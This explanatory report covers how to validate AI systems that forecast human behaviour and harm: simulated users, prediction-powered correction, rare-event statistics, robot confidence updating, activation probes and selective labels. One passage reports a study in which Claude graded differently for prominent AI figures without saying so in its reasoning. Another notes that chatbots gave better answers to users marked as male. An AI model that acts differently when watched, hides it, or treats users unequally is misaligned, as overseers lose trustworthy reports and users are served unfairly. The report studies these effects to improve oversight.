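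A developer could test an AI evaluator in the order NASA uses, inputs first and then components. The inputs are descriptions of the users, their circumstances and what they want, which real users could correct. The components are separate predictions, such as how many users will notice a mistake and how badly it will hurt the rest. A language model does not list these predictions, but testers can ask for each one, compare it with human data and check whether the answers are consistent with the overall forecast. The answers may still not show how the model reached that forecast.

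Changing one component at a time can help to locate an error. Gore and Milgram (2013), in *A Validation Approach for Complex NextGen Air Traffic Control Human Performance Models*, studied how long controllers take to accept an aircraft from a neighbouring sector. Their baseline model planned its work ideally and always knew how much time had passed. They then changed these two assumptions, separately and together. The average times, in seconds, were:

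| | Low workload | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real controllers | 27 | 30 | 44 |
| Baseline model | 23 | 42 | 102 |
| Model that takes tasks as they arrive | 25 | 37 | 69 |
| Model that misjudges time when busy | 23 | 42 | 110 |
| Model with both changes | 25 | 37 | 67 |

The baseline model would have passed a test run only at low workload, where its times did not differ significantly from the controllers'. At high workload it took more than twice as long as they did, because it let tasks pile up in a queue. Most of the improvement in later versions came from changing how the model chose its next task. Even the final version was too slow at high workload, and it did tasks in a different order from the controllers, which can't be seen in the average times.

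### Results the evaluator cannot have seen

An evaluator's forecasts should be blind, like the first control-room predictions in the Norwegian study. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* adds that organisers should define each failure clearly and compare the predicted reasons for it as well as the numbers.

The main difficulty in testing a language model is that its training data may include the answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared language models with people. Only one of the 53 tested the models on new scenarios alongside human forecasters.

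Vivalt's forecasts of economic trials show how much checking it takes to guard against leaked results. Vivalt chose papers released after a model's cutoff, but researchers often present results at seminars or post them in abstracts before the paper appears, so Vivalt also searched for such disclosures and excluded any paper with one. The models also had to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the 39 remaining papers but did for some of the excluded ones, so this check can detect at least some leaks. Vivalt then removed the papers that each model had forecast most accurately, up to half of the total. The models still did better on the rest than a forecast of the average effect, which suggests that leaked results did not produce their whole advantage.

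Testers can also check whether a model remembers a study by asking it for the effect size. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave for them came within 0.2 standard deviations of the published one. This is reassuring, though a model that cannot state a result may still have learned something from it. New human data are safer, so testers of a harm evaluator could commission several small studies and record its forecasts before collecting any data.

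### A floor and a ceiling for accuracy

An evaluator should at least do better than a simple rule, such as assuming that a new product will injure people at the same rate as the last one. Language models do not always pass this kind of test. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* describes simulations of 59,508 people in 62 countries, most of whom had read or done something meant to change their views or behaviour on climate change. Three small language models predicted individual answers with an average error only 7% larger than that of simple regressions. But they misjudged the effect of the interventions by about 9 percentage points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. Larger models might do better, and Vivalt's did beat their baselines.

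The upper benchmark for a human model should be lower than a perfect score, because people do not agree perfectly with each other or even with themselves. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that simulated about 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulations matched the people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

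Zhou and colleagues measured this ceiling for simulated customers by having three separate groups of people do the same tasks. The agent's success rates, compared at five levels of difficulty, differed between these groups by about 8 percentage points on average. The rates with GPT-4o's customers differed from those with people by just under 10 points, so GPT-4o had little room to improve on this measure. In communication style, though, people scored 87 out of 100 for similarity to each other, and GPT-4o scored 32. Zhou and colleagues report the parts separately because a single index would hide this contrast.

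Another limit is that chance variation in the human results makes a model look less accurate than it is. Vivalt estimated that this variation accounted for nearly 40% of the squared error in GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of the 538 effects with a known margin of error in the newest papers.

### Spread, known effects and difficult groups

Testers should compare the full distribution of simulated responses with the human distribution, especially the share of responses beyond the point where harm begins. In the example of the driver who has 10 seconds to take back control, that means comparing the share of real drivers who take longer with the share of simulated drivers who do.

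Too little variation among simulated people also makes weak results look strong. If they vary half as much as real people, a given difference between two warnings is twice as large in standard deviations. A significance test would then give the result expected from four times as many real people.

An evaluator's uncertainty can affect what to examine first. Vivalt ranked the forecasts by their average and then by their 90th percentile, a value that the result should exceed only one time in ten. The second ranking replaced 21% to 40% of the forecasts in the top tenth, depending on the model and period. A safety team with money for ten human trials might choose quite different designs if it looked at plausible bad outcomes instead of average ones.

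Another useful test is whether an evaluator can predict the direction of well-established human effects. For example, it should predict that people will refuse fewer dangerous commands after many harmless prompts. The test must also include changes that have no effect on people. According to Hullman and colleagues, Cui and colleagues found that language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in published experiments, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, its prediction of an effect would be no evidence that people would show it.

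Well-known effects may be in the training data, so testers should also alter the material. The climate study did this by rewriting three of the messages to remove or reverse their persuasive force. The simulated people's beliefs and support for policies generally moved in the right direction, but their actions, measured by a task that earned trees for planting, did not respond consistently. The models seem to have inferred behaviour from attitudes. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 in the real participants but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation, and it rose to 0.75 when a prompt made the model reason about values and beliefs. This is worrying for harm forecasts because a warning may change what people believe without changing what they do.

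An evaluator's predictions for subgroups need a separate test, on the same quantity it will forecast. Cui and colleagues' models reproduced 77% of main effects overall, but only 42% in studies of sensitive topics such as race and gender. In the climate study, only three of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini best predicted people's answers were also among the ten where it best predicted the effects. An evaluator that describes each group realistically may therefore still fail to predict what will hurt them.

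Easy and hard cases also need separate scores, and testers must define "hard" carefully. Seshadri and colleagues judged difficulty from five runs with one simulated customer, so luck could affect which tasks counted as hard. Zhou and colleagues instead used the agent's average success with all the simulators, which reduces the effect of luck and gives every simulator the same set of hard tasks.

### Changing the evaluator and its assumptions

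A forecast is of little use if it changes whenever someone rewords the question. Vivalt made every request twice, and for five of the six models the correlation between the two sets of forecasts was at least 0.96. Changing the prompt also had little effect on accuracy.

But a tester who chooses the prompt that best predicts people's answers without an intervention can get worse predictions of the intervention's effects. The climate study selected prompts using only data from people who had received no intervention, as a developer would have to do before a trial. The prompt that predicted these people's answers best gave the model examples from similar respondents, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on behaviour rose from 8 percentage points to 44. The prompt about values and beliefs improved the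 predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons, even though it predicted the answers less accurately than the examples did and made the link between belief and action less realistic.

Comparing several evaluators can reveal disagreements worth investigating. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar text may share the same errors about people.

Testers can also vary the assumptions about humans and see whether the verdict changes. In the choice between an operator and an automatic cut-off, the designers estimated the operator's failure rate at a tenth of the cut-off's, so the verdict holds for any error smaller than tenfold. Many of the trained analysts' estimates in Kirwan's study were off by more than that, so the designers would need data on real operators before choosing.

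The turning point is even more useful for comparing the two chatbots in the earlier example. Chatbot A, which relies on users to object to its mistakes, is safer than chatbot B only if more than half of them do. More than half of Huang's simulated users objected, but far fewer than half of real users did. A tester who knew that the comparison depended on this 50% threshold could settle it with a few dozen participants. In its guidance, the FAA asks aircraft manufacturers to reason similarly about assumptions they cannot validate. Using this method as a routine test of AI evaluators is a proposal.

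### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

An evaluator that fails some of these tests can still be useful if testers measure its error and subtract it. Choosing an accurate simulator is not enough. Hullman and colleagues cite calculations in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The errors were related to the quantity under study, so more predictions would not have averaged them out.

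Prediction-powered inference is a way of combining many predictions with a few real observations. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain the simplest version:

corrected estimate = average prediction in the large sample + average of (human result − prediction) in the small sample

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a medical chatbot leaves users with a dangerous misunderstanding. In 10,000 simulated sessions, 2% of users end up with one. The developer then recruits 400 people, and runs the simulator on the same 400 scenarios and user descriptions. Of the people, 6% end up with a dangerous misunderstanding, compared with 2.5% of the matching simulated users. The simulator is therefore 3.5 percentage points too low, and the corrected estimate is

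2% + (6% − 2.5%) = 5.5%

The result is below the 6% seen in people because the simulator predicted a higher rate of trouble in these 400 scenarios than in the full 10,000, which suggests that the 400 were slightly riskier than usual. The correction works even though the simulator is badly biased, because the bias appears in both samples and cancels out. According to *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), this requires the simulator's averages in the two samples to estimate the same quantity.

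The uncertainty has two parts:

standard error ≈ √(variance of predictions / 10,000 + variance of differences / 400)

The variance of the predictions is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The variance of the differences depends on how often the person and the simulated user went wrong in the same session. In the small sample, the person went wrong in 24 sessions and the simulated user in 10. Suppose both went wrong in 8 sessions. The difference is then +1 in 16 sessions, −1 in 2 and 0 in the rest, and its variance is 18/400 − 0.035² = 0.0438. The standard error is 1.06 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 3.4% to 7.6%.

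The benefit depends on this overlap:

| Sessions in which both went wrong | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 points | 3.7% to 7.3% |
| 8 | 1.06 points | 3.4% to 7.6% |
| 0 | 1.45 points | 2.7% to 8.3% |
| People alone, no simulation | 1.19 points | 3.7% to 8.3% |

If the simulator never goes wrong in the same sessions as people, using it makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it. Hullman and colleagues describe a refinement that avoids this by weighting the simulator by how well it tracks people. With an overlap of 8, the weight is about 0.73 and the estimate is 5.6%. With no overlap, the weight is close to zero and the estimate stays near 6%.

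With 8 shared sessions, the 400 people give an estimate about as precise as 500 people would without a simulator. Gains in practice have been smaller. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys. Statistical models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12% when estimating averages, and language models increased it by less. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. The gains are small because the effective sample size is about n / (1 − R²), where n is the actual sample size and R² is the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. An R² of 0.1 therefore adds only 11%.

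The method helps an AI evaluator mainly by removing bias, and a developer who uses it still needs people. Researchers have used it with language models to estimate survey answers and moral choices, but using it to estimate harm rates is still a proposal.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the 400 people represent the users in the 10,000 sessions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists this among the method's core assumptions. Suppose 10% of real users are seriously ill but none of the 400 volunteers are. Suppose also that the simulator's estimate is 3.5 points too low for healthy users and 15 points too low for ill ones. The correction should then be 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.65 points, which makes the true rate 6.65%. Recruiting more healthy volunteers would only make the developer more confident in the incorrect estimate of 5.5%.

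If the small sample includes some ill users but too few, giving them more weight can correct the imbalance. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports that existing versions of prediction-powered inference had no general way to handle such differences between the sample and the population, and proposes one. Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the sample entirely, unless we assume that its members respond like people who were tested.

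The developer must also not tune the simulator on the 400 sessions used to correct its predictions. A simulator tuned on them would show almost no error on those sessions but would still make errors elsewhere. It is safest to split the human data, using one part to improve the simulator and the other to measure its remaining error.

If 40 people each complete ten sessions, the 400 results are not independent, because a careless reader will be careless each time. With a correlation of 0.2 between sessions by the same person, the standard error rises by about two-thirds and the 95% range widens to about 2% to 9%.

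Correcting the average forecast does not correct the forecast for each subgroup. If 20 of the 400 people are over 75, the developer has only 20 observations for measuring the simulator's error in that age group, no matter how many older users the developer simulates.

### Harms too rare to count

Most serious harms are much rarer than 6%. If a harm has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per session, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent sessions is 0.999ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 sessions, so it takes about 3,000 sessions without a case to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. If one case occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 sessions, and if two occur, to about 6,300. In general, n sessions without a case rule out rates above roughly 3/n at the same confidence level, so ruling out rates above 1 in a million takes about three million sessions.

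The test can also fail products that meet the limit. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, 3,000 sessions will still produce at least one case 78% of the time. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs a product far safer than the limit, or many more sessions.

Even low rates of serious harm matter because so many people use AI. A chatbot that seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of its ten million users harms a hundred people. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

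Prediction-powered inference does not solve this problem and can hide it. Suppose 10 of 10,000 simulated sessions end in harm, and none of the 400 matched sessions do, with either people or the simulator. Every difference is zero, so the formula adds no uncertainty for simulator error. The corrected estimate stays at 0.1%, with a range of about 0.04% to 0.16%. But 400 human sessions without harm are compatible with a human rate as high as 0.75%.

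One alternative is to break the harm into steps and measure each by the best available method. For example:

P(injury) = P(dangerous reply) × P(user accepts it) × P(injury if accepted)

Testers don't need human participants to estimate how likely a chatbot is to give a harmful reply, because that probability concerns only the chatbot's behavior. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes methods that estimate it more efficiently than running the same prompt repeatedly. These methods do not predict how anyone will react to the reply.

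The second probability concerns a precursor, an event that comes before the harm and is common enough to count. Suppose 40% of users accept a dangerous reply about a medicine. An experiment with 400 people would measure that rate to within about 5 percentage points. Anthropic measured a precursor this way in its study of approval prompts, without putting the testers' own code at risk.

The third probability has to come from incident data, such as medical records, and may be the least reliable. If the records contain 60 people who took such a dose, 3 of whom were seriously injured, the rate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 14%. If the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the forecast is 2 injuries per million conversations, but this uncertainty alone widens it to between 0.4 and 5.6. People who took the dose and felt fine may never have seen a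 doctor, in which case 5% is too high. Multiplying averages, on the other hand, underestimates the injuries if the people most likely to accept bad advice are also the most easily hurt by it.

A new design may also make a precursor to injury less common without preventing injuries, for example if it stops only the mistakes that people would have caught anyway. Testers should therefore check that products with fewer precursors also had fewer injuries, wherever they have records of both.

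Incident reports can reveal kinds of harm that an evaluator misses. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (Maiorano, 2026) makes a similar comparison for less serious problems, checking simulated users' complaints against app reviews and customer support messages. The best score reported for one large app was 0.128, on a scale where 1 means the distributions of complaints are identical, and the scores were unstable when Maiorano resampled the data. Reviews don't record how many users had no problem, so even a high score would not have shown that a predicted failure rate was correct.

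Experiments cannot fill all these gaps, because researchers may not expose people to serious danger to count the injuries. They can use a fictional patient, a harmless file or a small sum of money, and correct any false belief before the participant leaves. These precautions protect participants but also change the situation, since someone deciding about a fictional patient's medicine has less reason to check the dose. Researchers also often need to exclude the people most at risk, such as those in a mental health crisis. Gore and Milgram note that engineers turn to human performance models partly for events too dangerous or too rare to study with real people. Developers will have the least human data to check the forecast against for those events.

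## Detecting a wrong human model during use

Tests before release cannot cover everything people will do with a system afterwards. Once it is running, the system can continually check its human model against what people do. For example, a robot that predicts where a person will step next can compare that prediction with the actual step a moment later.

### Losing confidence in a failing model

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this feedback to adjust how confidently a robot predicts. The robot assumes that people are noisily rational, with β setting how reliably they choose what the model rates best. Instead of fixing β in advance, the robot holds a probability for each of about ten values. After every action it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

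new P(β) ∝ old P(β) × P(observed action | β)

The robot's forecast is an average over the values of β, weighted by their probabilities. Probability shifts toward high values when people act as the model predicts, which narrows the forecast, and toward low values when they don't, which spreads the forecast over more possible actions.

Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains a person's current behavior, not of how rational the person is. If someone walks around a puddle that is missing from the robot's model, β should fall even though the person is behaving sensibly.

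A simple version has only two values of β, 3 and 0. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options whose values differ by 1. With β = 3 they take the better option 95% of the time, and with β = 0 they take it 50% of the time. The robot starts out 90% sure that β is 3. If the person takes the other option, the probability that β is 0 becomes

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.047) = 0.54

| Observed so far | Probability that β = 0 | Forecast chance of the expected choice |
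|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 91% |
| One unexpected choice | 54% | 71% |
| Two unexpected choices | 93% | 53% |

An AI's confidence in its model of a human recovers more slowly than it falls. An unexpected choice is 10.5 times as likely under β = 0 as under β = 3, but an expected choice is only 1.9 times as likely under β = 3 as under β = 0. It therefore takes about four expected choices to offset one unexpected choice.

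A long run of expected choices can also make the robot slow to react to unexpected ones. After ten expected choices, it takes four unexpected ones in a row to raise the probability of β = 0 above one half. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift slowly back towards equality, so that old evidence counts for less. If the robot in the example moves its probabilities 5% of the way to an even split before each update, two unexpected choices after the same ten raise the probability of β = 0 to about 86%. This also makes the robot react more strongly to the occasional unexpected choice, which even a person with β = 3 makes about 1 time in 21.

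Lowering β makes a forecast vaguer but does not correct it. If the person starts choosing the other option every time, the robot will eventually give that option a probability of about 50%, the most the rule allows, when the true probability is 100%.

### Recorded walks and a simulated drone

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small drone crossing a room where a person was walking. The person moved at about 1 metre per second and the drone at no more than 0.25, so the drone had to start moving out of the way early. Its planner rejected any path with an estimated collision risk above 1%.

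Sixteen people provided 48 recorded walks in three settings. The researchers replayed the walks while a simulated drone flew to its goal, and measured the flight time and the smallest distance between the drone and the person. They compared the adaptive method with a drone that always trusted its model (β = 10) and one that hardly trusted it at all (β = 0.05):

| What the person did | Distance kept by the adaptive drone | Its flight time |
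|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a known goal | About the same as the others | About the same |
| Walked around a coffee spill unknown to the drone | Greater than both | Shorter than both |
| Walked to two known goals, then to an unknown one | About the same as the others | Several seconds shorter than both |

The adaptive method therefore improved safety in only one of the three settings. When people headed for a goal outside the model, the predictions spread out and the drone became more cautious, but overall it stayed no further from them than the other two drones. The adaptive drone saved time, presumably because it could fly less cautiously while people were walking to goals in the model.

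The recorded people could not react to the drone, and distance is only a proxy for safety. The planner also estimated the risk of a whole flight from its single most dangerous moment, which understates the risk. Fisac and colleagues relied on constant replanning to make up for this. They also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

Keeping a record of failed predictions is still a clear improvement on Uber's software in the Tempe crash, which discarded the woman's past movements each time it reclassified her. An evaluator of chatbots could similarly compare how often users object to wrong answers with how often it predicted they would. This would extend the method to much sparser data, since cameras measured each walker's position about 235 times a second, whereas a chatbot may get one more message from a user, or none.

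### Reading a language model's picture of its user

If a language model makes the forecast, researchers can also look for its human model inside the program. As the model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read an attribute of the user, such as age, from these numbers:

P(attribute) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

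Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and w · x is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. To find the weights, researchers collect conversations in which they know the attribute and adjust w until the formula classifies them well. They then test it on conversations they held back.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, to detect a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Language models wrote the training and test conversations by playing users with assigned attributes. The best probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of the held-back conversations. The researchers then built a dashboard that showed users the chatbot's current estimate of each attribute and let them change it.

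Nineteen people tried it. After six turns of conversation, the picture of the user was right about 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. Over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, most of them from science or technology, but accuracy was much lower than in the test on invented users.

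*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports even higher accuracy, up to 100%, for probes that read attributes from users' self-introductions. But Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, asked in a talk whether such probes capture attributes of users or only of their words. If someone mentions owning a Rolls-Royce, a probe may classify them as wealthy based only on the car's name.

Chen and colleagues had noted that the probes' accuracy rose in the later stages of the model's processing, which suggested that the probes detected more than the raw text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by predicting the same attributes from short sequences of characters or words in the text alone. This simple method was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The invented users had been written to reveal their attributes, so Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy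 neither proves nor rules out that the model has an internal picture of the user.

Probes trained on obvious clues also do badly on ordinary conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on requests that began with a statement about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar requests but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. For natural conversations, the researchers compared the probes' answers with what the model said about the user when asked, so even a perfect score would not mean the model was right about the user.

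In the 2026 study *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, written profiles of readers formed clear groups in a model's activations, but the groups reflected the profiles' wording more than the readers' tastes. A probe predicted readers' favourite genres correctly 44.9% of the time, while guessing romance for everybody would have been right 53% of the time.

### Whether the forecast uses what the probe finds

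A probe can find information in a model's activations whether or not the model uses it. For example, a probe might show that an evaluator represents a user as a university graduate when the user left school at 16. This error may not make the evaluator's forecast wrong, because the forecast may not depend on education.

To find out, researchers can change the internal picture and see whether the output changes. Chen and colleagues shifted the activations toward one attribute or its opposite, then had GPT-4 judge which answer went with which attribute. With the most effective probes, GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that there were no direct flights.

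In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) require that a reading of a model's representation of its user agree with how the model behaves, and that editing the representation change that behaviour accordingly. They trained one language model to answer questions about a second model's activations. In real conversations, the trained model identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the second model directly. It agreed 73% of the time with the gender implied by the second model's later answers. The 73% figure is more useful for predicting what the second model will do, but the 61% figure bears on whether that model understands its users.

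Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared matched conversations with and without hints about a user's race, gender or age. Larger differences in the model's activations went with larger changes in its film recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the internal signal could suppress these changes, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. Whether they could remove one attribute's influence without affecting another's depended on the model and the attribute.

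Holmov and colleagues similarly found that editing one attribute in a Llama model changed its answers about that attribute 78% of the time, but also changed its answers about other attributes 37% of the time. So if an evaluator's forecast changed after an edit to the user's age, the cause might be a change in assumed income. These experiments measured advice, recommendations and answers about users, but none tested whether an edit changes a forecast of harm.

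Probes can find only the attributes that somebody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies in other languages. The descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers confirm their findings by other methods.

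Reading a model's written reasoning is relatively easy, but it can miss the user's influence. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. When the user was a prominent figure in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. These average effects are small, but the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials. An evaluator with this tendency might grade differently for its developers than for the public, and its reasoning would give little sign of it.

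### Comparing forecasts with what happened

People can behave exactly as an evaluator predicted and still be harmed more often or more severely than it predicted. To detect this, developers have to compare the evaluator's harm forecasts with later outcomes, but data on outcomes is scarcer than data on behaviour.

Suppose an evaluator assumes that users overlook 10% of a chatbot's dangerous errors, but they overlook 20%, so injuries happen in 1 in 500 sessions instead of the predicted 1 in 1,000. If the developer watches 3,000 sessions and raises an alarm at seven injuries, it has only a 39% chance of detecting the doubled rate, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. The developer can detect the problem more reliably by checking whether users overlooked each of 100 dangerous errors. An alarm at 16 overlooked errors has an 87% chance of detecting it, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. Developers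 should therefore record an evaluator's predictions of how people will respond, as well as its final forecast of harm.

Delayed and missing reports can make a forecast that is too low look too high. Suppose the evaluator predicts 100 injuries among this month's users, and 60 reports arrive within three months. If only 40% of reports about earlier products arrived that soon, the developer should expect 150 reports in the end. If half of injured people never report, the true number of injuries is 300. Past reports can show the usual delay, but someone has to survey a random sample of users to learn how many injuries go unreported.

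People who stop using a product cause a similar problem, because an injury may be why they left. If 1,000 people start using a financial adviser, 200 leave, and 16 of the 800 who stay report a serious loss, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6%, if nobody who left had a loss, to 21.6%, if all of them did. If the developer then traces a random 50 of those who left and finds that 10 had a serious loss, the estimate for all 1,000 is 5.6%, with a range of roughly 3.6% to 8.3%. Surveying more of the people who stayed would not have narrowed the range this way.

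### Outcomes that the system prevents

The hardest outcomes to check are those of actions the evaluator stopped, because nobody learns whether a blocked command would have done damage. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, in which doctors learn the true diagnosis only for patients they chose to test.

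The same gap appears wherever people are selected on the basis of a forecast. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) explains that a bank sees whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how well someone works only after hiring them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how past bail decisions prevent the outcomes that defendants' risk assessments are meant to predict from being observed.

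An evaluator can look accurate even when its forecasts for blocked commands are wrong, because those commands never run. Suppose it allows 9,000 commands, forecasting that 1 in 1,000 will be harmful, and nine turn out to be harmful. It also blocks 1,000 commands, forecasting that 30% would be harmful. The forecast matches the outcomes for the commands that ran, but the true rate among the blocked commands could be 3% or 60%.

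Retraining on the visible outcomes can make a model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model accepts only cases that turn out well. Retraining on these cases alone pushes the model's parameter to the largest value allowed, because the data contain no case that would count against raising it.

Giving more weight to the allowed cases that most resemble blocked ones helps only if such cases exist and the decisions didn't depend on something nobody recorded, such as how nervous a defendant seemed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even without such hidden factors, and proposes filling in missing outcomes with experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from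 Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) draws on several people's decisions, which can help because one person may allow a case that another would block.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, a 2026 study of neurological patients, experts estimate how patients would have recovered when treatment decisions made that impossible to observe. This is reasonable without better evidence, but experts can share an evaluator's mistakes about people. For example, trained analysts gave misled control-room crews a 2.5% chance of failure, but all seven crews failed.

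If the possible harm is small and reversible, the developer can allow a small random sample of the blocked actions. Suppose an AI blocks 1,000 commands and predicts that 30% of them would do damage. If 100 of them are run and 5 do damage, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 11%, so the prediction was much too high. The developer can run more dangerous commands in an isolated copy of the system. That would show whether a command deletes a file, but not whether the file's owner would have noticed in time to restore it.

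### What to do about a detected error

The quickest response is to widen the forecast, as Fisac and colleagues' drone does. But a robot that considers almost any human movement possible may find no path safe enough to take. Similarly, an evaluator that widened its forecast from 2% to a range of 1% to 10% might block most of what users ask for. If an available action, such as an automatic cut-off, is safe however people respond, the system can switch to it.

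An AI can also respond by deferring to a person. Milli and colleagues studied a robot that does this when its model cannot explain enough of its owner's early orders. This check suits a robot with no prior expectations. A robot with strong expectations might disobey even with a correct model, so its disobedience would be weaker evidence of an error.

Deferring to a person helps only if that person is reliable at what the system depends on them to do. If an evaluator finds that users approve dangerous commands without reading them, asking those users for more approvals will not make them safer. The system should send the decision to somebody else or refuse to run the command.

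Users can also correct a system's assumptions about them, as the dashboard allowed. Several of Chen and colleagues' participants valued this, but correct assumptions did not always bring better answers. Three users got more detailed replies after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also got better answers that way and was sad that those settings did not match her. In such a case, the developer has to change how the model responds to women as well as how accurately it identifies them.

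A lasting repair usually requires new data. Fisac and colleagues suggest using a fall in confidence as a signal to re-estimate the model's other parameters. But an unexpected result shows that the model is wrong but not why, and more data from the same product may fit several explanations. To help tell these apart in the case of approval prompts, for example, the developer could show a random group of users fewer prompts and see whether they catch more of the dangerous commands.
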